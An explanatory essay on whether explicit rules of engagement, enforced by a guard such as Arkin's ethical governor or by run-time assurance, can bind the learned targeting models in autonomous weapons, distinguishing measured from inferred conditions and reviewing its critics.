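# Whether explicit rules can bind learned targeting models

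## How a learned targeting system works and where rules are attached

An operator launches an autonomous weapon with a description of what it may attack and limits on where and when. The weapon then uses onboard sensors and software to find and attack a target. Such weapons have done narrow jobs for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. The international lawyer Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Machine learning is widening that use, because software that has learned from pictures to tell a tank from a lorry can search a road that both use.

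Commanders still limit such a weapon through explicit settings for target types, area, period and minimum confidence. Whether these settings control the behaviour that the weapon's learned parts acquired in training depends a good deal on how its parts are connected.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the individual target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs these weapons in the US forces, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model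 of tank does not. A weapon ordered to attack any tank of a given model in a certain valley is therefore autonomous, regardless of the valley's size.

US policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The directive requires senior officials to approve many of them before formal development and again before fielding. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive.

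### One engagement, from camera to release

The example in this section is a small camera drone circling above a road, assigned to attack armoured vehicles. The steps below follow a typical order, though real weapons merge or split them.

The camera delivers perhaps thirty frames a second, each a grid of numbers representing brightness or heat. Engineers choose the lens and the resolution, and nothing at this stage has to be learned from training data. The drone also carries a satellite-navigation receiver, an altimeter and a clock, which provide its position, its height and the time without any software having to recognise an object.

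Each frame goes to the detector, usually a neural network: a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, come from training. Its output is a list. Every entry has a location, which is a rectangle in the frame, a class label such as "armoured vehicle" or "lorry", and a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which rises with the strength of the match. In symbols, a detector with parameters $\theta$ turns an image $x$ into

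$$f_\theta(x) = \{(b_1, c_1, s_1), \dots, (b_k, c_k, s_k)\}$$

with $b$ for the rectangle, $c$ for the label and $s$ for the score. A score of 0.93 looks like a 93 per cent chance of being right, and it need not be one.

The operator can usually configure two things here: which labels count and the threshold, the score below which the system ignores an entry. Both settings apply to the list after the network has produced it, and neither changes $\theta$. The operator can choose only from the classes that the developers included in training, so if they included no class for ambulances, the operator cannot add one through the settings.

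A tracker then links detections from successive frames, so that forty rectangles in forty frames become one vehicle moving south at 30 km/h. Much of this is hand-written mathematics that predicts where an object should be in the next frame and looks for a rectangle nearby, though some trackers add a learned comparison of appearance. Engineers set how many frames with a match confirm a track and how many without one end it. When two vehicles pass close together, the tracker can switch from one to the other, and the second vehicle may then be given the first one's label and score.

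The decision component chooses which tracks to attack, when, and from what direction. It can be a short hand-written ranking (nearest first, air defence before transport) with priorities that the operator sets. It can also be a learned model, whose preferences come from training. The operator's settings can then affect its choices only where its designers gave it inputs for them. Either way, it outputs a proposal, such as "attack track 7 now".

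A guard, a separate component that can block or change what the model proposes, may sit between the model and the weapon. In the simplest design, the guard is ordinary code that checks each proposal against the settings and closes the release circuit only if every check passes. If the guard blocks a proposal, the system needs a fallback, which can be to circle and wait, fly home, or call the operator. Rules can also be applied at any earlier step, as a filter on labels or a priority in the ranking. The guard is the last place where a rule can stop a shot, but much of the information it receives has already passed through the detector.

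### What training puts in, and when it carries over

Training starts from examples that people have labelled: thousands of images with a rectangle round each vehicle and a name for it. The network begins with more or less arbitrary parameters. A formula called the loss measures how far its output lies from the labels, and an optimisation procedure nudges the parameters, over and over, in whichever direction makes the loss smaller. The aim is

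$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the labels people gave it, and $\ell$ the penalty for the mismatch. Nowhere in this procedure does anyone write down what an armoured vehicle is. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss will serve. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on open ground, open ground may come to raise the score for "armoured vehicle", and nobody will find a line of code that says so.

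Developers often train a learned decision component by trial and error in simulation, using a number called the reward instead of labels. The component learns whatever behaviour produced reward in the simulated missions.

Generalization is how a model behaves on inputs outside its training set. Developers estimate it by keeping some labelled images out of training and then counting the model's errors on them. An error is either a false alarm, where the model calls something a target when it is not, or a miss, where it fails to recognise a target that is there.

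Held-back images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a good result on them supports a forecast only about similar images. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a model and those it meets in use. It is common in war, where snow, smoke, netting, burnt-out hulls and the metal cages that crews weld over their turrets all change how targets look. An enemy also has a motive to cause it on purpose. The Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that make new tests necessary. These requirements are hard for a test programme to meet, because a test set cannot include a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

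### Rules of engagement and the settings made from them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a military authority's orders on when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war, for example to spare a bridge the army will need next week or to keep a neighbouring country out of the conflict, but they cannot permit anything the law forbids. Officers write ROE for readers with training and judgement, and can include notions such as "hostile intent" that cannot be expressed as a software setting. In NATO's procedure, as Sari describes it, staff check a planned target against the ROE when they validate it, which may be weeks before the attack. For an unexpected target, the check comes shortly before an authorised person approves the engagement.

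When a weapon picks its own targets after launch, nobody makes that late check on the particular object. The weapon carries a rule configuration, the explicit and editable settings that staff load before the mission. These settings express the part of the ROE for which engineers have provided a field.

The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive's glossary, however, calls for reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The directive therefore prescribes what a weapon must do when it cannot stay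 within limits of time and place, but accepts some rate of mistaken identity. These two standards fit the difference between clocks and neural networks rather well, though the drafters may not have had it in mind.

### Who chooses the target

Sari divides target selection into many steps and shows that people perform some of them even when the weapon is fully autonomous in the US sense. At one extreme, people do all the selecting for a missile that flies to fixed coordinates. At the other, a weapon would run the entire process on board, from discovering candidates to validating them as lawful targets. Sari considers that unrealistic for now, because even a headquarters, with far more computing power and data, does not automate the whole sequence. The most frequently cited case is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. According to Sari, the United Nations account of it, even taken at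 face value, does not establish that the drone carried out those earlier steps.

The weapons that matter here fall between these two cases. People approve the classes of object that the weapon may attack, build a profile for each class, and set how certain a match must be and which objects take priority if several qualify. The machine searches the area, detects candidates, decides which belong to an approved class, chooses one, tracks it and confirms the match before it strikes. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter statement of the argument, illustrates the difference between approving a class and identifying a member of it. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari is writing about the legal duty to verify targets, but this division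 of labour does not depend on one's view of the law.

How much the machine contributes depends on what it matches against, and Sari contrasts two weapons on this point. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a drone that destroys radars by diving into them. It flies to an area programmed by its operators, circles, listens for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, it aborts the attack. The operators need not know beforehand where any radar is, so the Harpy does select its targets. But it confirms a target by the same feature that defines the target category, an emission of a known type. An engineer can print the library and read it. A match does not prove that the emitter is hostile, because two armies that own the same radar will transmit much the same signal.

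The SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli firm Rafael, recognises targets with a learned model. According to the manufacturer's account, which Sari relies on, the weapon uses deep learning to acquire the characteristics of a target type before the strike, then compares them with the data from its electro-optical sensor. In standard use the operator selects the type and assigns a particular target to each weapon, so a person still makes much of the choice. Rafael says the user decides, through policy and rules of engagement, whether the weapon may attack another object when it cannot find the assigned one. The company has also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade, which would turn that rule of engagement into a setting in the weapon.

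Sari then considers a wider use, in which a weapon of this type searches an area for targets such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, whose positions nobody knows at launch. The weapon selects each target by what Sari calls learned proxy features, which stand in for the legally relevant ones. An artillery piece is a lawful target because of what it is and does, but the recogniser can use only those aspects of its appearance that lowered the loss in training. The operators of a Harpy and of such a weapon may fill in much the same form before launch, with a category, an area and a required match. But the Harpy's category entry relies on a signature library, while the other weapon's relies on trained parameters.

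### An invented configuration

The following rules are an invented example with simple numbers. A drone may attack only armoured vehicles with a score of at least 0.90, inside a 5 km by 5 km box, from 06:00 to 06:40, and at most twice. It may not attack within 300 m of a listed hospital or with a civilian seen within 50 m. Because the rules specify a general class of target and no particular vehicles, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

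Each line depends on a fact, called its condition. A condition is measured if the guard can check it with instruments that do not depend on the learned model, and inferred if the guard relies on a learned model to tell whether it is true.

| Line | What supplies the fact | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles only | The detector's label | Inferred |
| Score of at least 0.90 | The detector's score | Inferred |
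| Inside the 5 km by 5 km box | Navigation receiver, camera angle, range-finder | Measured |
| From 06:00 to 06:40 | Clock | Measured |
| At most two attacks | Counter on the release circuit | Measured |
| Never within 300 m of a listed hospital | The same instruments as for the box, and a list of coordinates | Measured |
| Never with a civilian seen within 50 m | The detector's label for anyone nearby | Inferred |

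The placing of the score line needs defending, because it looks like the most exact of the seven. The guard can compare 0.93 with 0.90 without error, but it has no way to check the 0.93. Suppose that at 06:12 the detector labels a combine harvester "armoured vehicle" with that score. The harvester is inside the box, two kilometres from the nearest listed hospital, with no attack made so far and no civilian detected. The attack would pass all seven comparisons.

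The box counts as measured even though the camera has to be pointing at something, because the guard can check it without identifying what that is. A laser range-finder returns the distance to whatever is in front of it, whether a tank or a boulder, and the guard can compute where the shot would land from that distance, the camera's angle and the drone's position.

The hospital rule covers only listed hospitals. The guard can compute the distance to each of these, but not to a hospital that doctors opened in a school yesterday. If the rule instead read "never within 300 m of a hospital", something on board would have to recognise hospitals, and the rule would move to the other group.

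The civilian line mixes the two. Fifty metres is easy to measure once a person has been detected, but the guard relies on the model to detect the person and identify them as a civilian. "Armoured vehicles only" lets a wrong attack through when the model raises a false alarm, as with the harvester, whereas the civilian line lets one through when the model misses a civilian. If the detector produces no entry for a woman standing under a tree, or labels her "soldier", this line will not block the attack. A high threshold protects against the harvester error, but applying it to civilians as well would make this problem worse, because the guard would then ignore a possible civilian at 0.6.

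## What it means for a rule to bind, and the first system designed to do it

A rule binds a system when the system cannot break it, whatever the learned model outputs. If the 5 km by 5 km box binds the invented drone, no disguise, unusual image or accident of training can cause a shot to land outside the box.

Stating this exactly takes a little notation. Let $w$ be the state of the world: the time, the drone's position, and what each nearby object really is. Let $P(w)$ be the set of actions that the rule permits in that state, $u$ the model's proposal, and $z(w)$ the conditions as the guard has them, whether from instruments or from a model. The guard $g$ turns the proposal into the action taken. The rule binds if

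$$g\big(u, z(w)\big) \in P(w) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and every } w$$

Because the statement covers every $u$, an engineer can rely on it without understanding the learned model. Even if a random-number generator replaced the model, the drone would not shoot outside the box. Covering every $w$ is harder because the permitted set depends on the world, and the guard has only $z(w)$. In the combine harvester case, the shot is a violation even though the guard's arithmetic is correct.

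No physical device meets the condition for every $w$, if only because a short circuit can fire a weapon with no software involved. Engineers therefore state the circumstances their claim covers, such as a navigation error below ten metres, and allow no exceptions within them.

### What falls short of binding

A developer can train and test a model until it rarely breaks a rule. The claim is then

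$$\Pr_{w \sim D}\big(a \notin P(w)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $D$ the mix of situations in the tests and $\varepsilon$ a small number. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 and a fleet assesses 50,000 objects in a campaign. Its commander should expect up to five violations, and that only if the campaign resembles the tests. The enemy has no reason to keep to $D$, and an enemy who finds a situation that fools the model can stage it again. A small $\varepsilon$ may still be good enough, and the US directive accepts one for mistaken identity. But the evidence for a low rate comes from counting errors, while the evidence for binding comes from examining the guard.

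Instructing the model is weaker still. A designer might give a learned decision component the coordinates of the box as another input. The component may then stay inside the box on every test flight, but only its learned parameters, which nobody wrote, keep it there.

A log of violations helps investigators and may make commanders more careful. It does nothing for whoever was under the shot at 06:45.

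Human approval is the hardest of these to classify, because a person who refuses does stop the attack. But the rule that binds in such a system is "no release without a signal from the operator's console", and human approval does not make "armoured vehicles only" any more binding. An operator who sees a blurred shape in a rectangle marked "armoured vehicle, 0.93" may well approve the attack on the harvester.

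### The argument in five premises

The case for saying that a guard makes the configured rules bind can be set out like this:

- **Premise 1:** Every use of force passes through the guard.
- **Premise 2:** The guard has the truth about each condition.
- **Premise 3:** The rule as written covers what its author meant.
- **Premise 4:** A safe fallback exists for whenever the guard blocks a proposal.
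- **Premise 5:** The model and configuration in use are the ones that were tested.
- **Conclusion:** The system uses force only within the limits its commander meant to set.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The release circuit may have a second wire that bypasses the guard. The label may be wrong, as with the harvester. The list of hospitals may be out of date, in which case the guard enforces the rule exactly as written but fails to carry out the commander's intention. A drone that the guard has blocked from firing may run out of battery over a town and come down with its warhead. A technician may install an updated detector after the tests, which then don't cover it.

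The second premise has to be judged separately for each rule, because the same guard can have correct information about the time and false information about the target. A single verdict on whether the guard binds the drone would therefore leave out most of what a commander needs to know.

### Whether all force passes through the guard

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the idea of a distinct entity, in software or hardware, that engineers attach to an existing machine to constrain it. Where they attach it matters for the first premise.

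*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a scenario in which NATO has fitted all its robots with excellent ethical controls, but as programs running on top of the operating system. Terrorists steal a robot, delete those programs and keep the rest. The paper concludes that the controls belong in a layer above the sensors and actuators and below all the higher-level software. Every planned action and every addition or change of a module would have to pass through that layer. A thief with enough skill could presumably replace the operating system too, so the proposal makes a bypass harder but does not prevent it.

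They check modules together to catch contradictions between them. In their worked example, a care robot has a module that obliges it to meet a patient's needs. Its stored facts include that the patient needs money, that the robot must have money to give any, that it has no legal way to earn money, and that the only remaining way is to sell drugs. Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes inspection on its own, but an automatic theorem prover run on all the statements at once finds the contradiction.

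Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also admit that the system they were then building failed their own requirement. It called its ethical reasoner only when software classed a situation as ethically charged. This design does not satisfy the first premise, because the reasoner is never called if the software fails to recognize such a situation.

End-to-end networks pose a different problem, because even a correctly placed guard may receive nothing it can compare with the rule. The invented drone had separate components with readable outputs. Its detector produced labelled rectangles, and its decision component named a track. An end-to-end network maps images directly to control commands, and any recognition is spread across intermediate numbers that have no assigned meaning.

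Such networks already fly real drones. *SkyDreamer* (2025) presents a racing drone that flies at up to 21 metres per second, using a network on its own computer that converts pixels directly into motor commands. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), the operator gives the network a picture of a destination. The network flies the drone towards it through surroundings it was not trained in, without computing an explicit estimate of where it is. Neither drone is a weapon, but the reasons for building them this way would appeal to a weapon designer. According to *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), chains of separate modules work less well when position errors, delays and sensor noise compound one another, and a single network is simpler to run on small hardware.

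Suppose an attack drone built on this plan destroys its target by flying into it. The guard receives a stream of thrust commands, which look much the same whether the drone is diving at a tank or a bus, so the rule "armoured vehicles only" has no label to act on. There may also be no single moment of release, because steering is most of the attack. If the operator specifies the target with a picture, the target setting becomes an input to the network instead of a filter on its output. It is then an instruction, which the drone follows only as closely as it has been trained to.

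Some of the rules can still be enforced. A separate navigation receiver and clock can keep the warhead disarmed outside the box and after 06:40, provided that only the guard controls the arming circuit. For the target type, a designer could try to read the missing label out of the network. *SkyDreamer* does something similar for position by decoding the drone's state from the hidden numbers of its world model, the part of the network trained to predict what comes next. But a target label read out this way would be one more estimate by a learned model. So would a label from a second detector mounted beside the first network, and the guard would then also have to work out which of the labelled objects the drone was flying at.

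Carmakers have faced a version of this problem. NVIDIA describes its driving software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end system that handles the core driving, with a parallel "classical" safety stack that provides redundancy and guardrails. So an end-to-end network can be paired with a guard. But a targeting guard has to identify the object in front of it, while a car's guard can do a lot of good just by detecting that something solid is in the way.

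Builders can make the first premise true by routing every command through one circuit, and an inspector can trace the wiring to confirm it. An end-to-end design still allows such a circuit, but it does not give the guard the information it needs to apply any rule about the target, so the second premise fails instead.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the first worked-out design for a guard of this kind, with funding from the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype that checks each lethal action a robot proposes against the law of war and the rules of engagement. A 2018 survey, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reports that the governor is generally credited as the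 first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. It is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within bounds.

The governor sits between the robot's behavioural controller, which proposes actions, and the low-level controllers and actuators that carry them out. Its designers call it a "deliberate bottleneck", meant to force a second opinion before any lethal act. In their notation, no response $\rho$ that reaches the actuators may belong to $P_{l\text{-}unethical}$, the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor lets a response through, changes it, or replaces it with the null response, in which case the robot does not fire. When it intervenes, it informs the robot's planning software and the operator. This design is close to the definition of binding, but differs greatly in where the facts come from.

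The governor stores its rules as constraints. Each is a record with fields for:

- its type, which is either prohibition or obligation
- its origin in the law of war or the ROE
- whether it is active on this mission
- a short and a long description for people to read
- a classification under a principle such as military necessity or discrimination
- a logical form, which is the only part that the software evaluates.

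For example, one prohibition forbids the robot to attack when both conditions in "target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark" are true. "Discriminated" means that the robot has told the target apart from people and things it may not attack.

A long-term memory holds constraints from the law of war, which apply to every mission, and a short-term memory holds constraints from the ROE, which staff enter for each mission. Changing the long-term memory requires "two-key" permission, meaning that at least two people must approve. This protects part of the fifth premise, since an officer acting alone cannot delete the rule about hospitals.

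For each proposed attack the governor goes through the following steps.

1. **Certainty.** The perception system must supply every candidate target with a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty $\lambda$. Staff set a threshold $\tau$ for each class before the mission. Below the threshold the robot may not attack, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor evaluates every active prohibition. If even one applies, it suppresses the attack.
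3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must apply. If the ROE permit an attack but do not require it, the robot carries on with its mission.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit.

The third step restricts the robot, even though it seems to compel it to kill. In a companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that permission to attack is not enough and that someone must also have stated in advance what the robot has to attack. If staff forget to list an obligation, the robot holds its fire. If they forget to list a prohibition, it may fire when it should not, so the third premise matters much more for the list of prohibitions than for the list of obligations.

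For the fourth step, the limit depends on the military necessity of the target, which staff grade from 1 to 5. The prototype used these values, which its designers describe as purely hypothetical:

| Military necessity | Greatest collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The search begins with the most effective weapon. The software finds the positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the least. If even that position would cause more harm than the table allows, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limits, the governor suppresses the attack.

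### Two simulated missions

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone flew a set route and could attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two "kill zones". The team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

In the first mission, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered for a funeral in a cemetery within the first kill zone. The scenario re-enacts a case the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The controller orders an attack. The governor's evidence includes assertions that the target is in the kill zone, is discriminated, is a muster of troops, and is close to a cultural landmark. The target's discrimination and its proximity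 to the landmark together trigger the prohibition quoted above, and the governor suppresses the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

In the second mission, a convoy stands in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor starts its search with the GBU-12. It rejects a release position that would damage the hospital, because the law of war forbids that, and any that would damage the apartment building, because that would exceed the limit for a target of this importance. It then finds a position that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

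That result depends on the order of the search. In the prototype's invented figures, a GBU-12 is 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and can harm civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire is 20 per cent effective and can harm them within 20 feet. The bomb satisfied the table, so the software did not try the missile. The governor minimised harm over the positions for one weapon but did not compare weapons. It worked as its designers had written it, but an officer who had read only "minimise collateral damage" might have expected something else.

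Most of the facts that decide these missions are about location. A map can supply the positions of the cemetery and the hospital, and the mission orders can supply the kill zones. These are measured conditions, or nearly so. But "Target is discriminated" is an inferred condition, and it was assumed to be true in both missions.

The designers themselves call it a "major assumption" that accurate target discrimination, with measures of its uncertainty, "can be achieved despite the fog of war". The governor is meant to act properly on that information once something else has produced it. The design therefore assumes everything in the second premise that concerns the target's identity. The certainty $\lambda$ and threshold $\tau$ correspond to the invented drone's score of 0.93 and cut-off of 0.90, and the governor can check $\lambda$ no better than the drone could check its score.

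The first premise also has an exception, because the companion report considers letting people override the governor. Its table combines the governor's decision and the operator's override by "exclusive or", so an override reverses the decision, whether it was to refuse or to permit. One operator can stop an attack, but permitting a forbidden one takes two authorised people, and the system then sends a record of it to legal counsel. Arkin and his co-authors suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to permit forbidden attacks, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

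That caution seems right, and the table's logic gives another reason for it. Suppose an operator overrides a permitted attack, and the override stays set. If a school bus then arrives and the governor withdraws its permission, a literal exclusive-or would reverse the refusal and enable the weapon. A safe implementation would have to treat "stop" and "fire anyway" as separate commands.

The companion report does not advocate neural-network learning for any of the ethical components. One component may adjust the constraints based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator must be told of the changes before the next mission. The operator must also read and accept every listed obligation before launch. The rules therefore stay legible, and the neural-network learning is confined to the earlier step of recognising targets.

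### The critics and Arkin's reply

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey directed his main objection at this division. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody has yet developed. It has no sensors of its own, so it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. He lists three things robots lack for distinguishing civilians from combatants. Their sensors can detect that something is a human being but not much more. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. And robots have no common sense about what is happening on a battlefield.

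Parts of Sharkey's critique are now out of date, and one part was too harsh from the start. Sharkey says that the governor has no inference engine, but the prototype included a logic interpreter that evaluated the constraints. Sharkey also thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might arrive within fifty years, but the SPICE-250 already recognises types of target with a learned model, its manufacturer says. The central objection still holds, because recognising a type of vehicle does not show who is a civilian, and better recognition does not give the governor a way to detect when the recognition is wrong.

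Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) illustrates the point about people with an example. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. A soldier could understand the scene, whereas a weapon might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. No threshold fixes this, because what matters is what these people intend. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise asks how anyone can ensure that the robot, including its governor, classifies such situations correctly in wars where fighters wear no uniform. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch also deny that software can weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which is a separate issue from whether the governor enforces the table it has.

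Sharkey also objects to Arkin's terminology. Arkin's wider design includes a variable called guilt, which rises each time people report an ethical violation and disables the weapon once it reaches a maximum. Sharkey compares it to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more honest name. The criticism of the name is fair, but the mechanism is still a respectable safety device. It is also the kind of rule that can bind, though it depends on somebody noticing the violations.

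In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that the comparison with Watt's device is misleading because it hides a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, but an army wants its robot to win, and the army also owns the governor and holds both keys. Matthias concludes that this clash makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. That seems too strong, since armies do accept safety catches they could remove. But the argument does show that two-key protection works against a rogue officer and not against a command that has decided to change the rules.

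In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replies to those calling for a ban. He does not claim to have a solution ready for the field and describes the work as "baby-steps". He says "profound technological challenges" remain, including target discrimination and recognizing people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. He supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards.

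Arkin compares robots with soldiers, who kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion. A robot need not protect itself, so when a target's identity is in doubt it can wait, or move closer and risk destruction, where a frightened soldier might shoot. Arkin (2015) says no unmanned system will ever be perfectly ethical in battle, but such systems could eventually do better than people in narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He argues that they should be used alongside soldiers, in high-intensity wars between states, where civilians are less likely to be near.

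Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) accepts that narrow missions may make discrimination much easier, but objects that "better than humans" relies on a contested moral theory that judges actions by their consequences. More important here, the comparison does not test whether a rule binds. A weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do has a lower $\varepsilon$, which could be an excellent reason to use it, but does not show that the rule against attacking civilians controls what it does. Arkin can cite ample evidence of how badly soldiers sometimes behave, but there was no corresponding figure for robots. The argument from caution also works only when a doubtful target receives a low certainty. If the perception system wrongly assigns a high one, caution will not prevent the attack.

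### What became of the idea

Most later versions of the governor are unarmed. Shim and Arkin rebuilt it in 2017 to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, according to the 2018 survey. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes subsequent work on "consequence engines", which simulate the outcome of each candidate action before filtering it, and on methods for formally verifying a governor's decisions. Some of the latest versions combine rules with learned estimates of risk. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), for example, pairs a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic check of compliance in a robot that handles objects. Designs that put a learned estimate inside the governor give up the separation that Arkin's team insisted on, and a rule that relies on that estimate depends on an inferred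 condition.

Arkin's work on weapons has turned from enforcing rules towards scoring compliance. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues that cites documents from 2024, proposes "readiness levels" for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the work, and two of the authors are at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. A score of 0 means that a proposed use is illegal, and a score of 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher scores give the percentage improvement on that minimum, and optional letters mark ethical capabilities beyond what the law requires.

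To calculate a score, the team would generate many simulated variants of a mission, then combine the mission's ethical difficulty, the capabilities shown in the weapon's design and test records, and the weapon's behavior in the simulated runs. The example is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. This time the team would also observe the weapon's target sensing, so a tester could find the old "major assumption" false, at least in a simulator. The score gives the commander a graded forecast to use in deciding whether to deploy the weapon. The paper marks its graph of ethical claims and evidence "under development" and reports no scores.

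## Rules about place, time and number, which a guard can check for itself

The case that rules bind is strongest when their conditions are measured. For the invented drone, those conditions are the box, the time window, the limit of two attacks and the distance from listed hospitals.

The limit of two attacks is the simplest of these rules. The guard keeps a count, closes the release circuit only while the count is below two, and adds one each time it does. Even if a fault makes the decision component request a shot a thousand times a second, the drone fires twice and then stops. The proof has two cases. If the guard passes a proposal, it has already checked that the proposal is in the permitted set $P(w)$. If it refuses, the drone does not fire, which this rule permits in every state $w$. The proof assumes nothing about how the learned model chooses its proposals, so it holds for any model.

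The guard has to keep its count of shots through a restart, or a drone whose computer reboots over the target can fire two more. The time rule has to specify whether it covers releases or explosions. A missile released at 06:39:50 that flies for 20 seconds explodes at 06:40:10, so if the commander meant that nothing should explode after 06:40, the guard must stop releases earlier.

Rules about movement are harder to enforce. Suppose the east side of the box follows a national border, and the commander forbids the drone itself to cross it. Refusing a command isn't enough, because a drone at speed keeps moving. The guard has to act before the drone reaches the border, and its designer has to work out how early.

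### Stopping short of a border

Suppose the drone flies straight at the border at 30 m/s and can slow by 5 m/s every second by tilting its rotors. Its stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, or $30^2/(2 \times 5) = 90$ m. If braking starts 0.2 seconds after the measurement, the drone covers another 6 m. If the navigation receiver can be wrong by 15 m, the guard must add that too, for a total of 111 m. A guard that takes over at that distance keeps the drone inside the box whatever the model commands. At 10 m/s the total is 27 m, so the margin depends on speed.

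Engineers call the general method run-time assurance: a simple, verified monitor checks an unverified controller and overrides it before it leaves safe limits. Let $x$ be the drone's state, meaning its position and velocity, and let $h(x)$ be the distance left to the border, with a minus sign on the far side. The admissible set contains every state that obeys the rule:

$$A = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

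A drone 10 m from the border and heading for it at 30 m/s is in $A$, but it will cross in about a third of a second whatever it is commanded to do. The guard must therefore keep the drone in a smaller set $S$ of admissible states, from each of which some available command keeps the drone in $S$ from then on. Control theorists call such a set control invariant. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) explains the smaller set in much the same way, but its formal definition requires only that some command make the next state admissible. If the guard checks every tenth of a second, this drone would meet that definition, because it will still be about 7 m short of the border at the next check.

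Computing the largest such set is usually impractical for anything with as many variables as an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get round this by starting from one backup manoeuvre that they trust. For the drone it could be "brake, then hover". Write $\varphi(t,x)$ for the predicted state after $t$ seconds of that manoeuvre, and $B$ for a small set of states, such as hovering well inside the box, in which the manoeuvre can hold the drone indefinitely. Then

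$$S = \Big\{x : \min_{0 \le t \le T} h(\varphi(t,x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \varphi(T,x) \in B\Big\}$$

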